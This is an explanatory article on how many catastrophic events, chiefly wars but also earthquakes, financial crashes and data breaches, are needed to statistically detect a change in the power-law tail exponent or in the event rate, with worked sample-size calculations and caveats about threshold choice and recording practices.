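# How many catastrophes it takes to detect a change in their tail exponent

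## What is a tail exponent, and what would a change in it do?

The tail exponent of a distribution describes how fast events become rarer as they become larger. Researchers estimate it for wars, earthquakes, pandemics, industrial accidents and insurance losses, where a few events do most of the harm and the average is a poor summary. A rise in the exponent would make the worst catastrophes less likely, and a fall would make them more likely. Either change would matter a great deal but would be hard to detect, because the events that do most of the harm are rare. How many of them it takes to tell a real change from luck is partly a mathematical question.

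Wars are the best-studied case. In the data used in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), the median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to count every death by deliberate violence between about 1820 and 1950, including murders. The two world wars account for about 60 percent of his total, according to *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (American Scientist, 2002).

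### The power-law tail

Human height has a typical value, and even the most extreme adults are within about a factor of two of it. Power laws have no such anchor. Above some minimum size, the chance that an event exceeds size x is

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

where x_min is the threshold and a is the tail exponent. Each doubling of x multiplies the chance by 2^(−a). With a = 2 an event twice as large is a quarter as likely, with a = 1 it is half as likely, and with a = 0.5 it is still 71 percent as likely. The factor is the same for the step from ten thousand deaths to twenty thousand as for the step from five million to ten million. A smaller a therefore means a heavier tail.

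The threshold matters because few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fits a power law to the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and places the threshold at 7,061 battle deaths. Only 51 of the wars are that large, and the estimate of a uses only those. The power-law form is also a working assumption. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn that we can rarely be certain a quantity follows a power law and can usually show only that the observations are consistent with one.

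The literature uses three versions of the exponent, which are easy to confuse. Many studies of war describe the probability density, the relative frequency of events of size close to x, instead of the chance of exceeding x. Differentiating the formula above shows that the density falls as x^(−(a + 1)), so the density exponent, α, equals a + 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and values over high thresholds, uses a shape parameter ξ. In its standard model, the generalized Pareto distribution, the chance that an event above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), where β sets the scale. For large y this falls as y^(−1/ξ), so a = 1/ξ.

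The letters do not help. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, write α for the quantity called a above, while Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, at one point use the words "tail exponent" for ξ. A few published figures, converted:

| What the study measured | Published figure | Parameter | a |
|---|---|---|---|
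| Interstate wars, battle deaths, 1823–2003 (Clauset) | 1.53 | α | 0.53 |
| Armed conflicts, all casualties, AD 1–2015 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 1.50 | ξ | 0.67 |
| Losses from nuclear power accidents (Chen and Wang) | 0.6–0.7 | a | 0.6–0.7 |
| Losses from cyber incidents (Chen and Wang) | 0.6–0.7 | a | 0.6–0.7 |
| Losses from earthquakes (Chen and Wang) | 0.6–1.5 | a | 0.6–1.5 |

The first two rows differ, although they look almost identical in their published form. The two studies count different deaths in different conflicts, so the gap between 0.53 and 0.67 is not a sign of change over time.

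### Why the average never settles

Most of the exponents in the table are below 1, which makes the mean of the distribution infinite. If we sort events into bands, each covering sizes twice as large as the band below, then moving up one band multiplies the expected number of events by 2^(−a) and the harm per event by 2, so it multiplies the expected harm by 2^(1−a). The total converges if a is above 1, because each band then adds less than the one below it. When a is below 1, each band adds more than the last (about 39 percent more expected deaths when a = 0.53), so the total has no limit. The same argument applied to squared sizes gives a factor of 2^(2−a), which is why the variance is infinite whenever a is 2 or less.

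Any actual list of events has a finite average, but that average is not a stable guide to the next list. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the largest event in a sample of n grows roughly as n^(1/a). When a is below 1, the largest event grows faster than the sample does, so the average keeps rising, in jumps, as larger events set new records. At a = 0.53, doubling the number of wars typically multiplies the size of the largest by 3.7. When a is between 1 and 2, the mean exists, but the usual margin of error around it does not, because it relies on a finite variance.

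No war can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean death toll must be finite, as Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge. To estimate it, they transform the casualty figures so that the upper limit, the world's population, becomes infinite, fit the tail to the transformed figures, and convert back. Their estimate is at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars, because no war in their data came near the limit. The largest relative to population, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms, killed about 19 percent of the people then alive. The limit therefore makes the mean finite but doesn't make the observed average a reliable estimate of it. Chen and Wang similarly defend infinite-mean models of bounded losses, arguing that these models often fit better and that a finite sample average can never rule them out.

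### Events that arrive at random

The standard model of catastrophes treats how often events occur separately from how large they are. Events above the threshold arrive as a Poisson process with an average rate of λ per year, which means that they occur independently of one another, with the same small chance at every moment. Each event's size follows the power-law tail, regardless of when the event happens or how large the last one was. If neither λ nor the tail exponent a changes over time, the model is stationary.

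Richardson proposed both parts of this model for war. In *The Distribution of Wars in Time* (1944), he showed that the number of wars starting each year closely matched the Poisson formula, and in other work he argued that their sizes follow a power law. With nearly sixty more years of data, Clauset finds that the interstate wars of 1823–2003 are still statistically indistinguishable from this model.

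Long calm stretches are ordinary under the model. Clauset illustrates this by supposing that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a randomly ordered line of them would pass very long runs of tiny people before a giant suddenly raised the average. During such a run, the walker might well conclude that heights had fallen, even though the population had not changed.

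Wars follow a similar pattern. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, conflicts with more than five million deaths came 93 years apart on average. If they follow a Poisson process with that average gap, the chance of no such conflict in any given 60 years is e^(−60/93), or about 52 percent. That figure may be too high, since the record for antiquity is thin and the true gap in recent centuries is probably shorter. Even so, a quiet half-century after a giant war is weak evidence of a change, and the average size of its wars will almost always be small compared with the average for a period that includes the giant war.

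The independence assumption is also a simplification. Richardson noticed a slight hint of contagion, where an ongoing war raises the chance that another begins.

### What a change would do

The two halves of the model combine into one expression. Events larger than x arrive at a rate of

λ (x / x_min)^(−a)

per year. A change in λ multiplies the frequency of every size by the same factor. If the rate halves, small wars and enormous ones both become half as common. A change in a works differently. It leaves the total number of events above the threshold alone and alters the mix, with an effect that is slight just above the threshold and grows with size.

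Take Clauset's threshold of 7,061 battle deaths and his exponent of 0.53, and suppose that the exponent rose to 0.93. A million is about 142 times the threshold. The chance that a war above the threshold exceeds a million deaths is therefore 142^(−0.53), or about 7 percent, before the change and 142^(−0.93), or about 1 percent, after it. The same arithmetic for other sizes gives:

| Battle deaths exceed | Chance if a = 0.53 | Chance if a = 0.93 | Ratio |
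|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58% | 38% | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 25% | 8.5% | 2.9 |
| 1 million | 7.2% | 1.0% | 7.2 |
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 1.6% | 0.07% | 22 |

Wars above the threshold have begun about once every three and a half years. At that rate, the change would make million-death wars happen about once every 350 years instead of once every 50. But it would be hard to see among the wars that happen often. The share of wars above the threshold that exceed 20,000 deaths would fall from a bit over half to a bit over a third, and it takes many wars to tell those two fractions apart.

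Both parameters can also change together, and a count of very large events alone cannot separate their effects. Million-death wars would become seven times rarer if a rose from 0.53 to 0.93, or if a stayed the same and wars of every size above the threshold started once in 26 years instead of once in three and a half. Telling these two cases apart requires data on smaller wars. Although both make million-death wars equally rare, they imply different odds of a war ten times worse.

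A change point is the date at which λ or a shifts. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes such a model for battle deaths, with one set of parameters before the date and another after it. Its best estimate of the date is 1950, though 1939 and 1965 are also likely. The exponent could also drift, and analysts can track this by re-estimating a over successive periods. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) does something similar within two wars, and notes that with few events in the tail, the estimated direction of change can flip for purely statistical reasons.

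### "No significant change" and "no change"

Researchers usually run a significance test to decide whether an apparent change is real. They start with a null hypothesis, which in this field is normally the stationary model, in which the rate and exponent stay the same throughout. They then compute a P value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines this as the probability that the chosen measure of discrepancy would be at least as large as the one observed if every assumption of the model were correct. The result counts as significant if the P value is at or below a significance level fixed in advance. That level is usually 0.05, which means accepting a false alarm in one case out of twenty when nothing has changed.

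The significance level controls only false alarms. The chance of detecting a real change is the test's power, which depends on the size of the change and the number of events. A common target is 80 percent, but power can be zero. Suppose the exponent rose from 0.53 to 0.93, and an analyst checks whether any of the next ten wars above the threshold, about 35 years' worth, exceeds a million deaths. The strongest possible evidence for a lighter tail is that none does. But with the old exponent, ten wars in a row stay below a million deaths 47 percent of the time, so no outcome could bring the P value for a lighter tail under 0.05. The analyst would report "no significant change" whether or not the exponent had changed. A test that uses the sizes of all ten wars does better than one that only counts those above a million deaths, though how much better depends on the sample sizes worked out in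 the next section.

Failing to find a change is therefore different from finding that there was none. A large P value means that the data are not unusual under the stationary model, but they may be no more unusual under a model in which the tail became much lighter or somewhat heavier. Halsey (2025) states in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that P values can be evidence against a null hypothesis but never for it. Evidence for stability has to come from something else, such as a confidence interval (the range of exponents reasonably compatible with the data) narrow enough to exclude any change that matters. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of significance tests are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

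Richardson saw the problem in his own data, which covered 299 outbreaks of war over the 432 years from 1500 to 1931. Counted year by year, the outbreaks fit a constant rate well. There were 223 years with no outbreak, where the Poisson formula predicts 216, and 142 years with one, where it predicts about 150. But when he counted the same outbreaks in blocks of 54 years, the totals ranged from 16 in 1716 to 1769 to 54 in 1824 to 1877. A constant rate would produce so wide a spread less than one time in a thousand. The yearly counts did not reveal this variation because dividing the record so finely blends busy and quiet periods, an effect he compared to mincing meat until nobody can tell fat from lean. Richardson concluded that when a test does not reject the Poisson law, one can say only that there is no objection to it so far, and that a more searching test might still find one.

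A small P value is evidence against a model's assumptions taken together, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. If the record of wars since some date fits the stationary model badly, the exponent or the rate of wars may have changed, wars may cluster, or their sizes may never have followed a power law.

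## How many events are needed to tell two tail exponents apart?

Suppose researchers suspect that the tail exponent changed on a particular date, which they chose without looking at the sizes of the events, and they use the same threshold before and after it. If the sizes follow a power law exactly, telling the two exponents apart takes about 15.7/(ln r)² events on each side of the date, where r is the ratio of the larger exponent to the smaller. If one exponent is 50 percent larger than the other, that is 96 events on each side. This is the easiest case, and a later section shows that it takes more events when the date is unknown.

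### Estimating one exponent

Divide each event's size by the threshold and take the natural logarithm. Call the result the event's log excess, Y. The power law for sizes then turns into

P(Y > y) = P(X > x_min e^y) = e^(−ay)

The log excess follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, the same distribution that describes the gaps between events in a Poisson process. Taking logs makes extreme sizes easier to work with. With a = 0.53, the sizes of wars have no finite mean, but their log excesses average 1.9. The Second World War, at about 2,350 times Clauset's threshold, has a log excess of 7.8, only four times the average.

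The usual way to estimate a is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. The density of one log excess is a·e^(−ay), so the logarithm of the likelihood for n events is n ln a − a Σyᵢ. Its slope with respect to a is n/a − Σyᵢ, which is zero when

â = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

The estimate is one divided by the average log excess. Statisticians call this the Hill estimator, after a 1975 paper, although Clauset and colleagues trace the formula to 1957 in their guide to fitting power laws. They also simulated 10,000 events with a true exponent of 1.5 and compared several methods. The Hill estimator gave 1.50, while fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes, long a common practice, gave 0.39 with a stated error of only 0.05.

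No single event dominates the estimate. The estimate for Clauset's 51 large wars is 0.53, so their log excesses must add up to about 51/0.53, or 96. The Second World War accounts for about 8 of the 96, and leaving it out would raise the estimate only to about 0.57.

For large n, the estimate has a standard error of a/√n. For 51 wars with a = 0.53, this is 0.07, the same uncertainty that Clauset and colleagues report for these wars in their study of escalation. Because the error is proportional to a, it is simpler to work with ln â, whose variance is about 1/n for any exponent. The relative error is about 14 percent with fifty events, 10 percent with a hundred, and 5 percent with four hundred.

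The estimate is also slightly too high in small samples, by a factor of n/(n − 1) on average. The excess is 11 percent with ten events and 2 percent with fifty. In their guide, Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50 events for a reliable estimate. With 50 events, the bias is negligible, but the random error is still 14 percent, and a comparison of two periods combines two such errors.

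### Comparing two estimates

The two exponents can be compared with an exact test. The sum of n log excesses, multiplied by 2a, follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If the exponent a is the same in both periods, it cancels when one average log excess is divided by the other, so the ratio of the estimates, â₂/â₁, follows an F distribution with 2n₁ and 2n₂ degrees of freedom. The difference is significant if the ratio lies in the outer 5 percent of that distribution. With 50 events in each period, the cut-offs are 0.67 and 1.48, so the later estimate must be at least a third below the earlier one or at least 48 percent above it.

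Seismologists have used the same mathematics for decades. An earthquake's magnitude is a logarithm of its size, so magnitudes above a threshold follow an exponential distribution, and the "b-value" that describes how fast large earthquakes become rarer is a tail exponent in other units. In *A Statistical Significance Test of the Difference in b-value*, Utsu (1966) derived the exact distribution of the estimate and used it to compare the foreshocks and aftershocks of the 1960 Chilean earthquake, whose b-values differed at the 98 percent confidence level. The statistical language R has a ready-made version of the F test, documented as *Two-Sample F-test For Equality of Shape Parameters for Type II-Pareto Distributions*. Researchers also still compare pairs of Hill estimates, and *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (2026) includes two tests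 of this kind.

### The number of events for a given change

For planning, a normal approximation is accurate enough. The difference ln â₂ − ln â₁ has a mean of about ln r (or −ln r, if the exponent fell) and a variance of 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects equality when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark 80 percent of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Squaring 2.80 gives the condition

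1/n₁ + 1/n₂ = (ln r)² / 7.85

and with equal numbers on the two sides,

n = 15.7 / (ln r)²

The table applies this to wars, starting from an exponent of 0.53 and assuming one war above the threshold about every three and a half years, the rate in Clauset's data.

| Ratio r | Exponent rises from 0.53 to | Events needed on each side | Years to collect them | Million-death wars become rarer by a factor of |
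|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.58 | 1,730 | 6,100 | 1.3 |
| 1.25 | 0.66 | 315 | 1,100 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 96 | 340 | 3.7 |
| 1.75 | 0.93 | 50 | 180 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 33 | 120 | 14 |

The required number of events grows with the inverse square of ln r, so it rises steeply as r approaches 1. Detecting even a change that would halve the frequency of million-death wars requires more than a thousand years of wars both before and after the change. The starting exponent affects only the second and last columns. A fall in the exponent requires as many events as a rise by the same ratio.

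Clauset's 51 wars are far fewer than most rows of the table require. Split evenly, with 25 on one side and 26 on the other, they give 80 percent power only if the exponent changed by a factor of about 2.2. A 50 percent change would reach significance about 30 percent of the time. An uneven split has less power, so splitting at a late date, such as the 1965 date that some studies of the war data use, would require an even larger change.

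Even so, using the size of every event is much better than counting only the largest, because all the events above the threshold, including the many modest ones, carry information about the exponent. In the earlier example of ten wars after a rise from 0.53 to 0.93, a count of million-death wars had no power to detect the rise. A test that adds up all ten log excesses would detect it about 48 percent of the time, at the same one-sided 5 percent level and with the old exponent known exactly.

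### A short old record sets a floor

Waiting adds events only to the later period. As n₂ grows, 1/n₂ shrinks towards zero, but 1/n₁ stays where it is. The condition for 80 percent power can then hold only if

n₁ > 7.85 / (ln r)²

which is half the number in the table. If the old record is shorter than this, no amount of later data is enough. The analyst would eventually know the new exponent almost perfectly, but would be comparing it with an old exponent that remains as blurred as ever.

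With 50 earlier events, the smallest detectable ratio is about 1.49. Detecting a ratio of 1.5 takes more than 1,000 new events, or over 3,500 years of wars at the current rate. For a ratio of 1.75, 50 new events are enough, and for a ratio of 2, about 25.

The floor can be lowered only if historians find more old events or if someone has a reason, independent of the record, to know the old exponent. Clauset mentions civil wars as one source of extra events, since they were about three times as numerous as interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. But they were also less severe, so a smaller share of them would pass the threshold. And if the two kinds were pooled and civil wars made up a growing share of the total, the exponent of the pooled data could change even though neither kind of war had changed.

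### What it costs to choose the threshold from the data

The formula assumes that the analyst knows the threshold above which the power law holds. In practice, the analyst has to estimate it from the data. Setting the threshold too high discards valid events, while setting it too low includes events that don't follow the power law. Clauset and colleagues proposed a popular method that tries every possible threshold and keeps the one at which the fitted power law is closest to the data. In simulations designed to be difficult, they found that the method located the threshold well when about 1,000 or more events lay above it.

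*On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (Drees, Janßen and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on data that follow a power law over their whole range, where the best choice is to keep every event. In large samples, the method discarded more than a quarter of the events about a quarter of the time, and more than half of them 8 percent of the time. This made the variance of the estimated exponent 88 percent higher than if every event had been kept. If an analyst selects a threshold this way in each period separately, the 96 events needed for a ratio of 1.5 rise to about 180. The usual confidence intervals treat the threshold as given, so nominal 95 percent intervals missed the true exponent more than 8 percent of the time.

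An unknown threshold can add even more uncertainty in war data. The guide by Clauset and colleagues includes an older set of 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring nations. The method keeps 70 of them, give or take 14, and estimates the exponent at 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.2. The simple formula a/√n gives an uncertainty of 0.08. By that formula, the 70 wars estimate the exponent about as precisely as a dozen would if the threshold were known.

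There is no agreed way to choose the threshold. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 procedures and note that analysts often ignore the uncertainty of the choice afterwards. Their main example is summer rainfall in Padua between 1878 and 2016. Several procedures accept the lowest candidate threshold, which keeps 663 rainy days. Another keeps either 54 or 20 days, depending on the range it searches.

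A fixed rule, such as always using the largest tenth of the data, removes the analyst's discretion but can invalidate the test. Quintos, Fan and Phillips (2001) show in *Structural Change Tests in Tail Behaviour and the Asian Crisis* that if such a rule includes too many events as the record grows, their tests become almost certain to give a false positive when the tail exponent hasn't changed.

An analyst who doubts that the power law holds right down to the threshold can instead fit the generalized Pareto distribution, which bends near the threshold and becomes a power law further out. This adds a second unknown, the scale. The number of events needed for a given precision then rises by a factor of (1 + a)², calculated from the variances that Belzile and Davison give. The factor is 2.3 at an exponent of 0.53 and 4 at an exponent of 1. To detect a rise from 0.53 to 0.80, the analyst needs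 about 265 events on each side instead of 96.

### Tails that only resemble power laws

More events reduce random error but not the error from using a wrong model. Clauset finds that the distribution of interstate wars curves below 7,061 deaths, and many other tails approach a power law only gradually. In such cases the Hill estimator measures roughly the average steepness of the curve above the threshold. *Statistics of extremes by oracle estimation* (2008) shows that in finite samples this average can stay far from the exponent of the extreme tail. The size of the bias depends on features of the distribution that, according to Belzile and Davison, are extremely difficult to estimate.

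The bias would largely cancel in the comparison if it were the same in both periods, but it can change even when the true exponent does not. For example, if the chance of exceeding x is 1/(1 + x/s), the true exponent is 1, but the Hill estimate with a threshold at s approaches 0.72 as the number of events grows. If every event then becomes half as large and the threshold stays where it was, the true exponent is still 1, but the estimate approaches 0.82. With an exact power law, halving every size would reduce the number of events above the threshold without changing the value the estimate approaches. Here it raises that value by 14 percent, and a test with enough events to detect a real change of that size, about 900 in each period, would usually report this spurious one as significant.

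The standard check is to plot the estimate against the number of events used and look for a level stretch, but the plot is hard to read. In *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis*, Schneider, Krajina and Krivobokova (2019) note that the curve can be highly unstable. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, recommend drawing it differently unless the data come from an exact power law.

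The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, poses a more basic problem because it has no tail exponent. On logarithmic axes its tail keeps getting steeper, but so slowly that it looks straight over a limited range. In their guide, Clauset and colleagues report that their goodness-of-fit test could not reject a power law for simulated lognormal data with 100 events or fewer. They also compared the two forms on 24 real data sets and could rule out the lognormal in only one. For the wars of 1816 to 1980, the lognormal fitted slightly better than the power law, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.46).

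If war sizes are really lognormal, a test for a changed exponent still detects a change in their distribution, but it can't justify the last column of the table. Its odds of a million-death war are extrapolated from many smaller wars, and according to the same guide, two curves that agree over the observed range can disagree enormously beyond it.

### Linked events and uncertain death tolls

The variance of 1/n also assumes that each event's size is independent of the others. If events came in pairs with matching sizes, 100 of them would provide only as much information as 50 independent ones. The sizes of wars may be linked when one conflict spills over into another. The count also depends on whether historians record a sprawling conflict as one war or several.

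In financial data, turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, and Quintos and colleagues found in simulations that this clustering reduced the power of their tests. They compared daily stock returns before and after July 1997, when Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia gave up their currency pegs, using a known-date test with a correction for dependence. The estimated exponent fell from 2.54 to 2.15 in Thailand, from 2.51 to 1.84 in Malaysia and from 2.80 to 2.05 in Indonesia. The last two falls were significant at the 5 percent level, but not by a wide margin. The published 95 percent intervals for Indonesia overlap (2.26 to 3.33 before and 1.51 to 2.60 after), and if the two periods are treated as independent, the difference is about 1.9 standard errors, just under the usual cut-off. The table's formula implies that reliably detecting a change of this size takes about 160 independent events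 on each side. The whole sample was some 930 trading days, and only the largest movements count as events.

Death tolls introduce a different kind of error, because estimates for the same war can easily differ by a factor of two or more. If each recorded toll equals the true toll multiplied by a random factor, and that factor varies as much for small wars as for large ones, the recorded tolls follow a power law with the same exponent, provided that the law also holds well below the threshold. Random errors of this kind then do almost no harm. That condition is doubtful for interstate wars, because their distribution bends away from a power law below Clauset's threshold and errors will push some of those smaller wars above it.

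Errors that depend on size are more damaging. Suppose chroniclers recorded the tolls of wars near the threshold accurately but exaggerated more for larger wars, doubling the toll of one as large as the Second World War. That would lower the estimated exponent by about 8 percent. If later records were accurate, the tail would seem to have become lighter when it had not changed.

Missing events can also make the exponent seem to change. Small wars are the most likely to be missing from old records. Suppose the true exponent was always 0.53, but the old record lacks half of the wars between one and two times the threshold. The estimate from the old record would be about 0.46, so the exponent would seem to have risen by 15 percent in the complete modern record. Adding more modern data would make this false rise look more certain. Doubling the threshold would remove it, but would also discard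 about 30 percent of the wars in the modern record.

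## Is a change in how often catastrophes happen easier to detect than a change in how large they are?

Detecting a given percentage change in the event rate takes about as many events as detecting the same percentage change in the tail exponent. But lowering the exponent by a fifth can double the number of giant catastrophes, whereas the rate has to double to have the same effect. So if giant catastrophes have become more common, a change in rate is much easier to detect as the cause than a change in the exponent.

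### Equal precision, unequal effects

When events arrive as a Poisson process at a rate of λ per year, the number in T years has a mean of λT and a variance of λT. The estimated rate, n/T, then has a relative error of about 1/√n, and its logarithm has a variance of about 1/n. The logarithm of the exponent has the same variance, so the same condition gives 80 percent power, with r now standing for the ratio of the two rates:

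1/n₁ + 1/n₂ = (ln r)² / 7.85

A change in the rate also changes the counts. If the rate doubles and the two periods are equally long, n₂ is twice n₁, and the condition gives about 25 events before the change and 49 after it. There is an exact test here too. If the rate never changed, each event's chance of falling in the later period was that period's share of the total time, so the later count follows a binomial distribution.

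With an exponent of 0.5, events at least 1,000 times the threshold make up 3.2 percent of all events above it. Their number doubles if λ doubles. It also doubles if the exponent falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because 1,000^0.1 is 2.0. The last column below assumes one event every three and a half years, the rate of large interstate wars.

| What changes | What the analyst tests | Events before | Events after | Years before the change |
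|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate doubles | Number of events above the threshold | 25 | 49 | 90 |
| Exponent falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | Sizes of events above the threshold | 315 | 315 | 1,100 |
| Either | Number of events above 1,000 times the threshold | 775 | 1,550 if the rate doubled, 775 if the exponent fell | 2,700 |

The third test needs about 25 giants before the change, and it takes some 775 ordinary threshold-crossing events to produce them.

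The gap between the first two rows comes from the formula for the frequency of events at least s times the threshold, λs^(−a). A 1 percent rise in λ raises this frequency by 1 percent, while a 1 percent fall in a raises it by about a·ln s percent, which is 3.5 percent in this example. The exponent has to move much less to have the same effect, and small movements take many events to detect. The gap widens as s grows and disappears at e^(1/a) times the threshold, which for interstate wars is about 47,000 battle deaths. Below that size, a change in the exponent is easier to detect than a change in λ.

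The 25 and 49 events in the first row show only that events above the threshold became more frequent. To conclude that giants also became twice as frequent, the analyst has to assume that the exponent stayed the same. Without that assumption, the analyst must estimate both the rate and the exponent in each period and compare the implied frequencies of giants. This takes about 320 events before the change and 630 after it, even though only the rate has changed. So many events are needed because more than 90 percent of the uncertainty about the frequency of giants comes from the exponent.

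### Conventional wars since 1950

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, test for a change in the rate of war using Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. It includes wars between military organisations, state or non-state, in which at least 500 people died in battle. From 1800 to 1950, wars began at a rate of about 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 wars would have begun in the next 61 years, but the database has 49. A Poisson process with an unchanged rate would produce 49 or fewer less than one time in 10,000.

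They repeated the test for every possible minimum size. Among wars above the median of 4,178 deaths, the earlier rate predicts about 40 after 1950, and 28 occurred, which gives a one-sided P value slightly above 0.03. When the minimum rises past about 8,000 deaths, the result is no longer significant even at the 10 percent level.

That could mean that large wars did not become rarer, or that there were too few of them to tell. Spagat and colleagues calculated the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real decline. They took a range of earlier rates, reduced each by 10 to 50 percent, and calculated how often 61 years at the reduced rate would produce a count in the lowest 2.5 percent of those expected at the earlier rate. Over the whole period, about 0.59 above-median wars began per year. At that rate, the test has less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent decline,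 but would probably detect one of 40 or 50 percent. It would probably miss a decline of 10 or 20 percent even if 1.5 wars had begun per year, the nineteenth-century rate for wars of every size.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because the method treats the earlier rate as known exactly when it is an estimate. The term 1/n₁ in the formula allows for the error in that estimate. At 0.59 a year, there would be about 89 wars in the 151 earlier years and, after a 30 percent slowdown, about 25 in the 61 later ones. Including the error lowers the chance of detection from about 46 percent to about a third and lengthens the wait for 80 percent power from about 150 years after the change to about 490.

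The binomial test, which allows for error in both periods, raises the P value for above-median wars from just over 0.03 to about 0.06. For all 252 wars, the P value is about 0.0005, which is still strong evidence of a slowdown. Both binomial P values are somewhat too low because earlier analyses of overlapping war data had already picked out 1950 as a likely date for a change.

The same wars provide much weaker evidence of a change in severity. After 1950, wars below the median size became half as frequent, and those above it became 29 percent less frequent. This raised the share of wars above the median from 48 to 57 percent, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance. Such a shift could still matter for the largest wars. If sizes follow a power law, a fall in the exponent from 0.5 to 0.43 would offset a 40 percent drop in the overall rate of wars, leaving wars at least 1,000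 times the threshold size about as frequent as before. Detecting that fall would take about 600 wars on each side of the change.

### Rate, scale and shape

Events can also change in scale, all becoming larger or smaller by the same factor. If sizes follow an exact power law with exponent a, multiplying them all by c multiplies the number of events above a fixed threshold by c^a and leaves the exponent unchanged. In data from above the threshold, a change in scale therefore looks the same as a change in rate. If the exponent is 0.5, making each war four times as deadly has the same effect on the tail as doubling the number of wars.

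*Statistics for heteroscedastic time series extremes* (Bücher and Jennessen, 2022) gives an example in which each observation is a draw from a stable heavy-tailed series, multiplied by a scale that drifts over time and shifted by a drifting constant. With a tail exponent of 1, the chance of exceeding a very high level is proportional to the scale at that date, and the constant makes no difference. The paper's test checks whether the largest observations in the record are spread evenly over time. A significant result means that extremes became more or less frequent, but the cause may be a change in scale rather than in the tail exponent. When observations depend on their neighbours, the usual critical values do not apply, so Bücher and Jennessen obtain new ones by resampling the data.

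The equivalence matters for war because better medicine can lower the number of battle deaths in each war. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that many soldiers who would once have died now survive their injuries, which makes the decline of war look larger than it is. With an exponent near 0.5, halving every death toll would reduce the number of wars above a fixed death threshold by about 30 percent, which is roughly the whole fall among above-median wars in Project Mars. Spagat and colleagues accept that medicine has saved lives, but they see this as part of the explanation for the decline in battle deaths, not a reason to doubt it. Injury data could help to distinguish a fall in the number of wars from a fall in their deadliness, but no consistent long-run series exists.

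Measuring deaths relative to world population creates a similar problem. Suppose the absolute sizes of wars follow an unchanging power law with an exponent of 0.5 and the population triples. The rate of wars above a fixed number of deaths per 100,000 people then falls by 42 percent. In Project Mars, the evidence of decline is stronger and extends to larger wars when sizes are adjusted for population. The adjustment is useful for estimating the risk to a randomly chosen person, but a decline in adjusted sizes does not show that wars themselves have become rarer or smaller.

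As the previous section showed, a change in scale can also be mistaken for a change in the exponent if the tail is not an exact power law. In a generalized Pareto distribution with a scale of 1 and an exponent of 1, 9 percent of events exceed the threshold by more than 10. Doubling the scale raises this to 17 percent, and so does lowering the exponent to 0.64. But the chance of an excess above 1,000 is 0.2 percent if the scale doubled and 0.9 percent if the exponent fell. Smaller events can also help to tell the two apart, since 67 percent exceed the threshold by more than 1 if the scale doubled and 55 percent if the exponent fell, but using them requires the distribution to have the right form near the threshold.

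### Changes in what gets recorded

The number of recorded events also depends on who compiles the list and what they include. Correlates of War, which compiled the list of interstate wars that Clauset analysed, includes nineteenth-century wars only if Britain or France recognised the belligerents as states. Its interstate list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. Wars began half as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950 in this list, but nearly twice as often in Project Mars, which has no such rule.

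Data breaches, in which an organisation loses control of personal information, show how quickly such effects can appear. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) defines the reporting propensity as the number of breaches reported divided by the number that occurred. When Australia made reporting mandatory, notifications rose 712 percent from the previous year, when reporting was voluntary. No plausible change in the underlying rate would be that large. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, counted 1,205 notifications in 2025, 8 percent more than in 2024 (*Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*). Even with over a thousand notifications in each year, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in twenty if breaches followed a Poisson process.

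A new law that raises the chance of reporting equally for breaches of every size changes the apparent rate but not the exponent. But most reporting rules depend on size. Washington State requires companies to report breaches that affect more than 500 residents, while Indiana requires them to report all breaches that affect its residents. As a result, 90 percent of the breaches Washington publishes affect more than 500 state residents, compared with 7 percent of those Indiana publishes. A national database that adds a state like Indiana would show more breaches and a smaller typical size even if the underlying risk had not changed.

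The measured frequency also depends on what counts as one event. A 2017 breach at the travel company Sabre affected many of its business clients. One widely used database recorded it as a single event, while state authorities recorded one event for each affected company that reported it.

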